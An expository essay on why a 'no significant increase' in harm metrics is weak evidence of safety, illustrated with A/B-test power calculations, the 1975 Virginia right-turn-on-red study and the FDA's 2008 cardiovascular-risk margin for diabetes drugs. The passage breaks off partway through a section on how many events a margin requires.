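# Reading non-significant harm metrics as evidence of safety in product launch decisions

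## What a non-significant result says about harm

A launch decision (also called a ship decision at technology companies) is the choice to release a product change to all its intended users, hold it back or alter it. Organisations usually test the change first, and often find "no statistically significant increase" in some measure of harm. Many then treat the change as safe. This is sound if the test was large enough to detect a harm worth worrying about. Otherwise, the result provides almost no information about safety, and the launch decision depends on the organisation's rule for interpreting such results.

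Companies usually test changes to software and websites with a randomised experiment, or A/B test. They randomly assign users to a control arm, which keeps the old version, or a treatment arm, which gets the new one. Because assignment is random, a difference between the arms that is too large to be explained by chance is evidence that the change had an effect. The larger companies start more than 100 of these tests every business day, according to *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022), a paper on the statistics that experimenters most often misread.

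Each test tracks several metrics. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how the streaming company Spotify sorts them. A success metric is one the change should improve, such as minutes of music played. A guardrail metric is one the change must not worsen, such as minutes of podcasts played, which could fall if listeners switched from podcasts to music. A harm metric is a guardrail metric that counts injuries, losses or other damage.

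### The terms of a statistical test

The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, usually that the change makes no difference. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption in the analysis were true. A result is non-significant when its p-value is above the significance threshold, a cut-off that the analyst fixes in advance, by convention at 5%.

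A type I error, or false alarm, is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, and a type II error, or miss, is failing to reject one that is false. Power is the probability of a significant result when an effect of a stated size is real, so it equals one minus the type II error rate for that effect. A 95% confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that a test at the 5% threshold would not reject. Over many valid studies, 95% of such intervals contain the true effect.

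*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) sets out these definitions and lists 25 misinterpretations, including the belief that a non-significant result shows the null hypothesis to be true. A high p-value means only that the data would be unsurprising if there were no effect, and the same data may be just as unsurprising if there is a large effect.

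People with statistical training very often misread a non-significant result as a sign that an effect does not exist. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) reviewed the discussion sections of 599 psychology articles. They estimate that 76% to 85% of articles discussing a non-significant finding made this error, and that only 4% to 8% raised the possibility that the study had missed a real effect.

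Experimentation software can make the same mistake routine. *Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta employees, examines launches that should leave users' experience unchanged, such as moving a service to new code. According to the paper, most experimentation platforms label such a launch safe if the confidence interval contains zero. A small test produces a wide interval, which nearly always contains zero, so a change passes more easily when the team collects less data.

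### A doubled harm that usually goes unseen

Suppose a file-storage app has an error that wipes the files of 1 user in 10,000. The company tests a new feature with 50,000 users in each arm. The feature doubles the error rate, but nobody knows this. On average, the control arm will have 5 cases and the treatment arm 10.

Actual counts can differ considerably from those averages by chance. For rare, independent events, the variance of a count is about equal to its mean, so the difference between the arms has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of √(5 + 10), or about 3.9 cases. A two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction, gives a significant result at the 5% threshold when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. That is about 7.6 cases here, which is larger than the true difference of 5.

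Kohavi and colleagues derive the standard approximation for power:

power = Φ(δ/SE − 1.96)

where δ is the true difference, SE is its standard error and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With δ/SE = 5/3.9 = 1.29, power is Φ(−0.67), or about 25%.

Even that figure is too high, because the bell curve fits counts this small badly. An analyst can instead calculate exactly how often a fair coin would split the cases between the arms at least as unevenly as observed. Power drops to about 18% with this exact test. With 15 cases in all, the p-value falls below 5% only if at least 12 are in one arm. A doubling produces a 10 to 5 split on average, which gives a p-value of about 0.30.

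The company will most likely find no significant increase in destructive errors, even though the feature doubles them. If the company then releases it to 50 million users, about 5,000 more people will lose their files over a period as long as the test.

A test's power depends on the size of the effect. The same test has about a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold rise in the error, but only about a 10% chance of detecting a 50% rise. A one-sided test, which is reasonable for a harm, raises the power to detect a doubling to about 36%. Adding users can raise it much further. Kohavi and colleagues' rule of thumb is that each arm needs 16σ²/δ² users for 80% power at the 5% threshold, where σ² is the variance of the metric per user and δ is the difference to be detected. For an event this rare, the variance is close to the rate itself, about 0.00015 averaged over the two arms, and δ for a doubling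 is 0.0001. The test therefore needs 240,000 users per arm, nearly five times as many as the company used.

Analysts have to choose the effect size in a power calculation before the test, by judging how large an effect would matter. Some instead plug in the observed difference afterwards and report the "observed power". Kohavi and colleagues show that this number only restates the p-value, so any p-value above 0.05 gives an observed power below 50%, whatever the sample size.

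The same problem arose earlier in medicine, where Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling trials "negative" when they found no significant difference. Their example is a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and an injection treatment. The researchers had estimated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100, which gave them a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about was real. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

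### How far the result should move belief

"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", the title of a note by Altman and Bland, has become a maxim, but taken literally it is too strong. If an alarm would raise the probability of harm, then no alarm must lower it, because the probability before the test is a weighted average of the probabilities after each possible result. How far it falls depends on how likely harm was to trigger an alarm, as an essay on the site Read the Sequences explains.

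For a test result the size of the fall is easy to work out. Call the probability of harm before the test the prior and the probability afterwards the posterior, and write both as odds (the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm). If the harm is real, a non-significant result turns up with probability 1 − power. If there is no harm, it turns up with probability 0.95. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the two:

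posterior odds of harm = prior odds of harm × (1 − power) / 0.95

If a team gives its feature a 10% chance of doubling the destructive error, the prior odds of harm are 1 to 9, or 0.111. With 25% power, a non-significant result multiplies those odds by 0.75/0.95 = 0.79, giving 0.088, so the probability of harm falls from 10% to about 8%. With 90% power, the multiplier is 0.105 and the probability falls to about 1.2%. The two results would look the same in a launch review that recorded only "not significant".

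| Users per arm | Power against a doubling | Multiplier on the odds | Posterior from a 10% prior | Posterior from a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 25% | 0.79 | 8.1% | 44% |
| 115,000 | 50% | 0.53 | 5.5% | 34% |
| 235,000 | 80% | 0.21 | 2.3% | 17% |
| 315,000 | 90% | 0.11 | 1.2% | 10% |

A non-significant result is therefore stronger evidence against harm when the test has more power. At 5% power, as in the octreotide trial, the multiplier is exactly 1, so the trial's non-significant result should not have changed anyone's beliefs. The last column of the table shows that a team with good reason to suspect a feature is harmful still faces about a one-in-ten chance of harm after a non-significant result from a powerful test. Kohavi and colleagues point out that a company that runs thousands of experiments can estimate its priors from its past results instead of guessing.

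The same arithmetic applies to tests without a control group. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety tests in which evaluators give an AI model prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Suppose the model gives harmful answers at a rate of either 1% or 0.5%. If 520 prompts draw out none, the odds of the higher rate fall to about 0.07 times what they were, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. For 0.1% against 0.05%, the multiplier is 0.77, and for 0.01% against 0.005%, it is 0.97. With the number of prompts fixed, a clean result is less informative for rarer harms, which include many of the harms people most want to exclude.

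The purpose of a launch test is to change what we believe about harm, and a non-significant result can be very likely correct while changing that belief very little. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) models a field where 10% of the hypothesised effects are real and studies have 35% power, and finds that a non-significant result is correct 93% of the time, against 44% for a significant one. Anyone who said "no effect" without running a study would already have been right 90% of the time, so the null result raised that figure by only three points. A significant result raised the probability of a real effect from 10% to 44%. Null results in this model are therefore more often correct but change belief less, which undercuts the paper's conclusion that they are the more informative kind.

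The formula suits a manager who hears only the words "not significant". Somebody who sees the counts can make a better estimate, and may reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose the test of the file-storage app ends with 10 cases in the treatment arm and 5 in the control arm. That split is about 2.3 times as likely if the feature doubles the error as it is if the feature does nothing. The team's 10% probability that the feature doubles the error should therefore rise to about 21%, even though the p-value is 0.30. If the split were 7 in treatment and 8 in control, the probability should instead fall to about 3%. Greenland and colleagues point out that even a test with 90% power against some effect can return a non-significant result when the data fit that effect better than the null hypothesis.

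Several non-significant results can also add up to strong evidence of an effect. Greenland and colleagues give the case of five studies of one hypothesis, each with a p-value of 0.10. None is significant, yet the combined p-value is 0.01. Altman and Bland describe how doctors were slow to appreciate the value of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Only 5 of 24 trials had shown a significant effect, but all of them together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. In a launch review, the same mistake can hide a harm instead of a benefit. If a company tests a feature five times and destructive errors rise each time with a p-value of 0.10, it has good evidence of harm, even if it recorded each test as showing none.

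### Not measured, weakly measured, bounded

When someone reports no evidence that A causes B, Altman and Bland advise asking first whether there is any information at all, and then looking for the size of the association and its uncertainty. Their advice distinguishes three situations that are often all described as "no significant increase".

In one case, nobody measured the harm. The app may not log wiped files, or the test may end before users notice the loss. The test could not have raised an alarm even if the feature was harmful, so its result multiplies the odds of harm by 1 and leaves the probability unchanged. A large sample doesn't help, because a test with half a million users per arm can show whether a feature raises minutes of use without providing any evidence about deleted files.

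In another situation, the company measured the harm, but with low power, as in the 50,000-user test. With 10 cases against 5, the confidence interval runs from about 3 fewer cases per 50,000 users to about 13 more, which includes both a small improvement and a rise to more than three times the old rate. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a paper on AI agents whose software tools fail without warning, reports such results candidly. In its six control comparisons, the observed differences in completed tasks were all within 3 percentage points of zero. The paper adds that the comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least about 17 to 23 points, and it warns against reading the results as evidence of equivalence.

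In the last situation, the company measured the harm precisely enough that the whole confidence interval lies below the level that would change the decision. With 500,000 users per arm, 52 cases against 50 give an interval from about 18 fewer cases to about 22 more. This rules out a doubling, which would have meant 50 more. The data still allow a rise of up to 44%, and whether that is tolerable depends on the consequences of the extra cases, which statistics cannot settle.

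*A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) compares three invented medical trials, all with p-values above 0.05. In a trial of 400 patients, the confidence interval runs from a 48% lower rate of bad outcomes to an 18% higher one, which supports almost no conclusion. In a trial of 8,000, it runs from 13% lower to 4% higher. In the third, it runs from 7% lower to 3% higher, which rules out any important benefit or harm. The guide criticizes most papers for the way they would report all three, as "no significant difference".

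Showing people a confidence interval makes them less likely to read a non-significant result as "no effect", though some still do. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, review 55 studies of how trained people read statistics. In research on Australian university students, 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw it as a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw it as a confidence interval.

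A narrow interval also depends on the assumptions behind it. If users who lose their files delete the app, and the company counts errors only among those who stay, the interval may be narrow but centered on the wrong number, because the harm to those who left goes unmeasured. Where the measurement is good, a team can make the interval's bound on harm a condition of launch. In *Significance Testing Cuts Both Ways*, a talk to transport researchers, Harshman (2004) argued that a claim of "no difference" should need evidence as strong as a claim of difference. A non-inferiority test applies this standard. It starts by assuming unacceptable harm and allows the launch only if the data rule out harm beyond a margin fixed beforehand. When the harm is unmeasured or only weakly measured, the data can't settle the question, and the decision falls to whoever set the burden of proof, which determines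 which side loses when the evidence is too weak.

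## Right turn on red in Virginia, 1975

In February 1975, Virginia's legislature, the General Assembly, asked the state's highway and road-safety agencies whether to change the law on turning right at a red light. Since 1972, drivers had been allowed to make the turn, after stopping, only where a sign permitted it. Most western states allowed it everywhere except where a sign forbade it, and eastern states were starting to adopt the same rule. Whether Virginia should adopt it too was a launch decision for the whole state. Signs allowed the turn at 8.6% of the traffic-light approaches where it was physically possible, and the new rule would allow it at about 80% of them.

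Allowing right turns on red was attractive because it would save fuel that cars burn while idling. State researchers had six months to study the question. In their report to the governor and legislature, *Right Turn on Red* (1976), Parker, Jordan and colleagues estimated that the turn saved each delayed driver 14 seconds and that the general rule would save over 3 million gallons of gasoline a year. They recommended the general rule, although 64% of the Virginia traffic engineers they surveyed wanted to keep the existing law and only 9% preferred the new one. They based their safety case on finding no significant increase in crashes.

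### What the crash counts showed

Parker and colleagues compared crashes at 20 intersections in the year before and the year after signs allowed right turns on red. They also counted traffic conflicts, in which a driver brakes or changes lanes to avoid a collision, at 17 approaches elsewhere.

| Measure | Before | After | Change | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with injuries | 43 | 60 | +40% | 0.09 |
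| Crashes with property damage only | 265 | 277 | +5% | 0.61 |
| All crashes | 308 | 337 | +9% | 0.25 |
| Traffic conflicts | 171 | 148 | −13.5% | 0.20 |

The p-values in the table are a rough check based on the same approximation as the file-storage example. The authors ran their own tests and found no significant difference in any of these measures. They concluded that allowing the turn had not increased crashes at the sites.

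The injury figures cannot support that conclusion. Injury crashes rose by a factor of 60/43, or 1.40, without adjusting for growth in traffic. The standard error of the logarithm of that ratio is √(1/43 + 1/60), about 0.20, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 to 2.06. The data are consistent with anything from a 6% fall in injury crashes to a doubling.

The study also had little chance of detecting a smaller rise that would still matter. A true increase of 20% would have added 8.6 injury crashes on average, but the standard deviation of the difference was about 9.7, so power was only about 14%. To reach 80%, the study would have needed ten times as many crashes, or roughly 200 intersections like these, observed for a year before and a year after.

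The counts should have increased concern, because a split of 60 to 43 is about three times as likely if allowing right turns on red raises injury crashes by 20% as if it has no effect.

Traffic growth explains part of the rise. The reported rate of all crashes rose 4%, from 1.79 to 1.86 per million trips through the intersections, which implies that traffic grew by about 5%. If the same growth applies to injury crashes, their ratio falls from 1.40 to about 1.33, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.96. The number of people injured also rose only from 69 to 72, a much smaller increase than in injury crashes. These are good reasons to doubt that the true increase was as large as 40%, but they don't show that there was no increase.

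Even a serious effect of turning right on red would barely change the total number of crashes, because most crashes at an intersection have nothing to do with right turns. The result for all crashes looks more reassuring, with an interval from about an 11% fall to a 21% rise after the adjustment for traffic. A review of the police reports found 10 crashes in the second year that directly involved a turn on red, and another 5 that possibly did. If all of these were additional, they would have raised the total by 3% to 5%, and the study had less than a 10% chance of detecting a change that small.

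The study proposed that right turns on red had shifted crashes from one type to another without adding any. Rear-end collisions had fallen slightly and angle collisions had risen. But traffic growth alone would have raised the total from 308 to about 324, and the actual total was 337. The excess of 13 is about what would be expected if the turn-on-red crashes were added to the rest. Chance could easily have produced it too, since the standard error is about 25. The totals are therefore not enough to tell a shift from an increase.

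### How a weak result became a finding of safety

The report's language was more confident toward the front. The chapter on crashes included a warning to apply the results only to intersections like the ones studied. According to the abstract, no increase would be expected under the general rule. According to the conclusions, the turn saved time and energy "without compromising highway safety." In the covering letter, the highway commissioner and the director of the state's Highway Safety Division went further: "We can discern no significant hazard to motorists or pedestrians." By then "significant" had lost its statistical meaning, and a legislator would reasonably have taken it to mean "important."

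The paper also treated non-significant results differently depending on their direction. It acknowledged that the 13.5% fall in traffic conflicts was not significant, but still called it an indication that the turn might reduce the potential for accidents. The abstract dropped that qualification and said that conflicts "are actually reduced." The paper treated the 40% rise in injury crashes as no rise, although it was the stronger evidence of the two by the rough p-values above. The paper's theory of a shift between crash types also relied on non-significant changes.

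The overall fall in conflicts is also less reassuring than it looks. It came mainly from rear-end conflicts, which dropped from 129 to 103. Conflicts that directly involved a turn on red rose from 4 to 17, though some increase was inevitable because drivers were now making the turn legally and more often. Near misses between cars in a queue are a poor proxy for those with people on a crosswalk, and there were too few pedestrian conflicts (7 before and 3 after) to measure a change.

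The choice of sites made the problem worse. When Virginia first allowed the turn in 1972, its engineers put signs at a small number of approaches where they thought it would be safe. These typically had few right-turning cars, low speed limits, little congestion and few pedestrians. The 20 intersections came from that group. The paper acknowledges the bias but argues that using the same sites in both years controlled for it. That supports a comparison between the two years at those sites, but it doesn't show what would happen at the thousands of approaches that engineers had not chosen, where the new law would allow the turn.

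The study barely measured harm to pedestrians. It described pedestrian safety as probably the most serious objection to the turn and noted that few statistics existed, but the researchers then looked for the harm at places with few pedestrians. They also observed some busy streets in Raleigh, North Carolina, and saw few conflicts, but they had no figures from before the rule changed.

The energy crisis may also have hidden some harm, because Americans drove less and more slowly during it. The authors wrote that this strongly affected crash trends between December 1973 and May 1974. They chose early sites to limit the overlap, but at many of them the year after the signs went up still included some of those months. They had no similar intersections without signs to help them estimate how much of the change in crashes was due to the crisis.

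### Adding up weak studies

The authors supported their own data with a review of seven earlier studies. They judged that only one met their standards for both design and site selection, and that most were inconclusive. But all except one had reached similar conclusions, and they thought this agreement made the studies more valuable together than individually.

Counting non-significant results in this way is much less informative than combining the effects that the studies measured. If seven independent studies each had the same 14% power as the Virginia injury comparison, and the turn raised injury crashes by 20%, all seven would be non-significant about 35% of the time (0.86 to the seventh power). If the turn had no effect, all seven would be non-significant about 70% of the time. Seven non-significant results would therefore only halve the odds of a 20% rise.

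Of the seven studies, those from California, Colorado and North Carolina provided even less evidence, because they had no figures from before the turn became legal and so could not measure a change. The Californian researcher found that the turn was involved in 0.3% of all crashes and 0.8% of injury crashes, and concluded that it added no hazard. Parker and colleagues rightly objected that this conclusion was unproven.

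The studies that did compare two periods had mixed results. In Oklahoma, the crash rate at 79 intersections fell by 4.7%. In Indiana, a researcher named May made two comparisons covering 54 intersections. Total crashes fell and injury crashes rose in both, but none of the changes was significant. May used only sites with many accidents, where crash counts tend to fall anyway if the researcher picked them in a bad year. The rise in injury crashes is harder to dismiss, especially since the same thing happened in Virginia. The summary left out this pattern and reported only that neither state had a significant adverse change.

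The exception was a study of four intersections in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, where total crashes rose by 21%. Parker and colleagues suggested the result might be invalid because there were so few sites. That objection is fair, but it applies equally to small studies that found no increase.

They also telephoned traffic engineers in eight states that had adopted the general rule. All eight reported no noticeable increase in accidents, but none had a standard procedure for recording whether a crash involved a right turn on red. Georgia and Ohio had changed their laws only that July. Georgia, Kentucky and Colorado had adopted the rule without any studies, against the advice of their highway departments. States considering the rule then used earlier states' failure to notice a problem as evidence.

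Ezra Hauer, a road-safety researcher at the University of Toronto, made the Virginia case well known among road-safety statisticians. In *Reflections on methods of statistical inference in research*, Hauer (1983) argued that knowledge about road safety accumulates gradually because conclusive experiments are difficult to conduct. *The harm done by tests of significance* (Hauer, 2004) uses right turn on red as one of its cases. In it, he attacked the habit of testing each new set of data without regard to earlier studies, which he compared to "trying to sink a battleship by firing lead shot at it."

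Hauer illustrates the problem with four other studies of the turn. In these studies there were 24, 313, 92 and 87 crashes, where 19, 287, 74 and 81 would have been expected without it. If the expected figures are treated as ordinary counts, none of the four increases is significant, and the smallest p-value is about 0.16. But all four studies found increases, and together they come to 516 crashes against an expected 461, an increase of 12% with a p-value of about 0.08. Hauer chose these studies to illustrate the problem, so they can't replace a full review, and including the decreases in Oklahoma and Indiana would lower the estimate. Still, they show that four reports of "no significant effect" can together contain moderate evidence of harm.

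Harshman, who spoke at the same 2004 conference session as Hauer, agreed that the error was widespread but wanted to keep significance tests. He argued that officials sometimes have to give a yes-or-no answer, for example on whether to outlaw right turns on red. Virginia's injury figures would have failed the non-inferiority test he favoured unless the state was willing to accept a near doubling of injuries.

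### What larger studies found

Stronger evidence came after nearly every state had changed its law. *Adoption of right turn on red*, a 1982 study by Paul Zador and colleagues, used police records from six states, including Virginia, that adopted the general rule between 1974 and 1977, and from three states whose laws stayed the same. The researchers looked only at crashes involving right turns at traffic lights, where any effect should be easiest to see. These crashes increased by over 20% more in the states that changed their laws than in the others.

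The increase was larger for pedestrians, about whom the Virginia study had almost no information. Crashes between a single vehicle and a pedestrian rose by 57% relative to the comparison states. The increase was 79% in urban areas and 110% for elderly pedestrians.

This design avoids several of the earlier weaknesses. Statewide records contain far more crashes than 20 intersections do, and they include busy streets as well as carefully selected quiet ones. The unchanged states also provide an estimate of how the energy crisis and traffic growth would have affected crashes anyway. Three states are still a small comparison group, and some other difference between the two sets of states could account for part of the gap.

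Zador (1984), in *Right-Turn-on-Red Laws and Motor Vehicle Crashes*, reanalysed the data and estimated that right-turn crashes rose by about 18% across all traffic lights in the places that adopted the rule. Turning on red was legal at only about 80% of those lights, so the estimated increase at the lights where it was legal was about 23%. After reviewing the other available studies, Zador estimated that pedestrian crashes at those lights rose by about 60% and bicycle crashes by about 100%.

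David Preusser and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about pedestrians with a simple before-and-after design. The CMF Clearinghouse's *Permit right-turn-on-red* (2009), an entry in a federal database on the effects of road-safety measures, gives their estimate as an 81% increase in pedestrian crashes. The unadjusted standard error is 40 percentage points, so the interval is about 3% to 159%. The database also gives an adjusted standard error of 88 points, which would make the result non-significant. Under the rule Virginia's researchers applied to injury crashes, an 81% increase could then count as no increase. The estimate is much more convincing alongside Zador's results, which came from a different design and are in the same direction.

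Right-on-red crashes killed few people. Streetsblog's *It's Time for Cities to Rethink Right Turns on Red* (2018) cites a federal report of 924 deaths over 11 years, or 84 a year nationwide. More than 500 of those killed were walking or cycling. The total is better read as an upper limit, because the federal fatality records do not show whether the light was red when the driver turned. A large percentage increase in a rare kind of crash can still account for only a small share of national traffic deaths.

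Researchers and traffic officials still disagree about the rule. Fleck and Yee (2002), in *Safety Evaluation of Right Turn on Red*, defended California's safety record and disputed that the turn makes collisions more likely. They accepted that pedestrians had a legitimate concern about drivers who look left and ignore people crossing from the right. The Mineta Transportation Institute's *Safer Intersections* (2025) summarised new research that found the turn generally unsafe for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers.

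### Whether the rule was worth its cost

Virginia's decision could have been right even if the turn caused some injuries. The general rule took effect in January 1977. In a follow-up for the state, *The Impact of General Permissive Right and Left Turn on Red Legislation*, Parker (1978) recommended keeping the rule unchanged because its benefits far outweighed its disadvantages. Whether the original report supports the decision on those grounds depends on what its cost-benefit calculation included.

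The 1975 calculation did include a cost for crashes. Parker and colleagues estimated that the general rule would save drivers $9.4 million in time a year, valued at the minimum wage of $2.10 an hour, and $1.7 million in fuel. They subtracted $437,839 a year for crashes and a small amount for maintaining signs, which left a net benefit of about $10.6 million a year.

But the crash figure included no injury costs. It was based on the 10 crashes that had definitely involved the turn, none of which had hurt anyone. Their property damage came to $2,419, which was multiplied by 181 because the general rule would allow the turn at 181 times as many approaches as the study had covered. The calculation excluded the 5 possible turn-on-red crashes, 2 of which had each injured someone. It also excluded the 17 additional injury crashes at the 20 sites, because the study had already concluded that there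 was no increase.

They called their method conservative because it used the highest reported costs and the lowest reported savings. Yet total property damage at the 20 intersections had risen by about $9,600, nearly four times the amount they used. Leaving out a possible rise in injuries because it is not significant means assuming that its most likely size is zero, when the best estimate from the data was well above zero.

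After allowing for traffic growth, the study sites had about 15 more injury crashes than expected. Scaled up by the study's own factor of 181, that is roughly 2,700 a year across Virginia. At that rate, the general rule would have broken even if each injury crash cost society about $4,000. Most of the benefit is saved time, so if only fuel savings are counted, which were the reason for considering the change, the break-even cost would be under $500 per crash.

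The scaling factor may be much too high. Applied to the 10 definite crashes, it gives about 1,800 turn-on-red crashes a year, but Parker found reports of only 75 in 1977, most of them with only minor property damage. The gap may be partly due to the study sites, which had higher than average traffic, and partly due to under-reporting, since the 1977 count relied on what officials had recorded. If the true number of additional injury crashes were a tenth of the scaled estimate, the break-even cost would rise to about $40,000 per crash, and the rule would look much easier to defend.

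The rule's benefits may therefore have outweighed its harms, but the report did not show that they did. To set a launch threshold based on the consequences of each kind of error, the state would have needed to put a price on injuries and estimate a range for how many there might be, which the confidence interval could have supplied.

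## The US drug regulator's margin for heart risk in diabetes drugs

In December 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale, set a limit on the increase in heart risk it would accept from new type 2 diabetes drugs. Virginia's 1975 study had set no such limit for injuries. The FDA asked companies to rule out, before approval, an increase of 80% or more in the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. Eventually they had to rule out a 30% increase. A trial with only a few dozen of these events could find no significant increase and still fail to meet the FDA's requirement.

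### The dispute over rosiglitazone

The FDA acted after a dispute over rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia. The agency had approved the drug in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. There was good evidence that lowering blood sugar protects the small blood vessels of the eyes and kidneys, but its effect on heart attacks was much less certain, even though cardiovascular disease causes more than 65% of deaths among people with diabetes.

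Nissen and Wolski (2007) pointed out in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* that the approval trials were too small to settle whether rosiglitazone raised the risk of heart attack. Five of the trials submitted to the FDA had a total of 1,967 patients on rosiglitazone and 793 on other treatments. If 0.6% of the comparison patients had heart attacks, about the rate in the later trials, and rosiglitazone raised the risk by 43%, there would have been about 5 heart attacks in the comparison group and 17 in the larger rosiglitazone group. The trials would have had about 10% power to detect the increase.

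Nissen and Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic carried out a meta-analysis, combining the results of 42 trials with 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone and 12,283 on a placebo or other drugs. They reported odds ratios, which are almost the same as risk ratios for events this rare.

| Outcome | Rosiglitazone | Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 86 | 72 | 1.43 | 1.03 to 1.98 | 0.03 |
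| Cardiovascular death | 39 | 22 | 1.64 | 0.98 to 2.74 | 0.06 |

Adding up patients across trials undoes the randomisation, so the raw totals for heart attacks can mislead. They seem to contradict the odds ratio, since 0.55% of the rosiglitazone patients had a heart attack, compared with 0.59% of the others. ADOPT, one of the larger and longer trials, gave other drugs to twice as many patients as received rosiglitazone, while in the smaller and shorter trials combined, most patients received rosiglitazone. The comparison total therefore includes more people who were in a trial long enough to have a heart attack. Nissen and Wolski avoided this problem by comparing patients only within each trial and then combining the results.

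Nissen and Wolski's estimate was still fragile. The confidence interval for heart attacks only just excluded 1, and they acknowledged that reclassifying a few events could change the odds ratios. They had no access to individual patients' records. Most of the trials had no central committee to check whether reported heart attacks were real, because the trials were not designed to study heart attacks. Nissen and Wolski called for larger trials and said that one already under way, RECORD, might help.

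Medical Xpress (2010) reported that an updated meta-analysis had again found a higher risk of heart attack with rosiglitazone and suggested that the drug's risks outweighed its benefits. The FDA restricted the drug's use that year. In 2013, when rosiglitazone had been on the market for 14 years, the FDA removed most of the restrictions after a re-examination of RECORD did not confirm the higher risk.

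### The 2008 guidance

FDA (2018) staff later listed rosiglitazone as one of several warnings in a background paper on the rule. Another was muraglitazar, a diabetes drug that never reached the market. In its trials, 35 of 2,374 patients on the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 in the control groups. The risk ratio was 2.23, with an interval from 1.07 to 4.66. Each of the three outcomes was more than twice as common on the drug, but none of the increases was significant by itself, so an analyst who tested the outcomes separately could have reported no significant increase.

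In the ACCORD trial, doctors lowered some patients' blood sugar more aggressively than usual, and 257 of those patients died, compared with 203 under standard treatment. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast events occur in two groups, was 1.22 (confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46), meaning a 22% higher death rate with aggressive treatment. The result made it harder to assume that a drug that lowers blood sugar must also protect the heart.

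In July 2008, a panel of outside advisers voted 14 to 2 that companies should rule out unacceptable cardiovascular risk for every new drug of this type. The FDA published its rule that December, in *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008). It depends on the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio:

| Upper bound before approval | What the FDA expected |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | More data, if necessary from a large safety trial, before the company applied |
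| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | Approval possible, then a further trial to bring the bound below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | Approval possible, generally with no further cardiovascular trial |

In all cases, approval also depended on the drug's overall benefits and risks. The FDA asked companies to include older and sicker patients, run longer trials, and have an independent committee check each event without knowing which treatment the patient had received. The guidance was not legally binding, but the FDA applied it to every new type 2 diabetes drug, whether or not earlier trials had shown a warning sign.

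### How a non-inferiority test works

An ordinary safety comparison is an inferiority test. It starts from the assumption that the drug does no harm, and blocks approval only if the data contradict that assumption. The FDA's rule is a non-inferiority test, which works as follows:

1. Before the trial, the researchers choose the harm metric and the margin. In the diabetes trials the metric was usually a patient's first heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death, and the final margin was a ratio of 1.3.
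2. The null hypothesis is that the drug is unacceptably harmful, meaning that the true ratio is 1.3 or higher. The alternative is that it is below 1.3.
3. After the trial, the researchers estimate the ratio and its 95% confidence interval.
4. If the upper bound is below 1.3, they reject the null hypothesis and the drug passes. If the upper bound is 1.3 or higher, the drug fails, even if there is no convincing evidence that it does harm.

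The test does not use the lower bound. A drug whose true ratio is 1.3 has a 2.5% chance of passing, because the upper bound falls below the true value in only 2.5% of trials. A more harmful drug has a smaller chance.

How to choose a margin depends on the comparator. If the new drug is replacing an effective one, the margin must be smaller than the old drug's advantage over a placebo, or a drug that does nothing could pass. The diabetes trials compared the new drug with a placebo, each added to the patient's usual treatment, so the margin was the amount of extra cardiovascular risk the FDA would accept in return for lower blood sugar.

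Statistics alone cannot determine the margin. Most of the 2008 panel thought an upper bound somewhere from 1.2 to 1.4 was reasonable, according to the FDA background paper. The guidance does not explain the choice of 1.3, or of 1.8 for the earlier stage. The two stages make sense as a compromise that lets a company sell a useful drug sooner if it commits to collecting better evidence afterwards. The drawback is that patients take the drug in the meantime, when the data may still be consistent with an increase in heart risk of up to 80%.

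A ratio also doesn't show how many people would be harmed, because that depends on their risk without the drug. In one large trial, about 3.7 of every 100 patients on placebo had a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death each year. Among such patients, a ratio of 1.3 means about 1.1 extra events per 100 people a year, and 1.8 means about 3. Among healthier patients with a yearly rate of 1 in 100, a ratio of 1.3 means 0.3 extra events per 100 people a year.

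Some researchers instead set the margin as a difference in percentage points, which has a different weakness, as it becomes more lenient when fewer people have events than expected. If researchers expect 10% of the comparison group to have an event, a margin of 3 points is equivalent to a ratio of 1.3. If only 5% do, the same 3 points allow a ratio of 1.6. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* (2024) found that recalculating margins from the observed event rates changed the outcome of 1 in 4 trials. The paper suggests that using both kinds of margin may be safest.

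### How many events a margin requires

The precision of the estimate depends on the number of events, so a trial with thousands of healthy patients may still give an imprecise estimate. If d events divide about evenly between two arms of equal size, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is √(2/d + 2/d), or 2/√d. On the same logarithmic scale, the upper bound is the observed value plus 1.96 standard errors.

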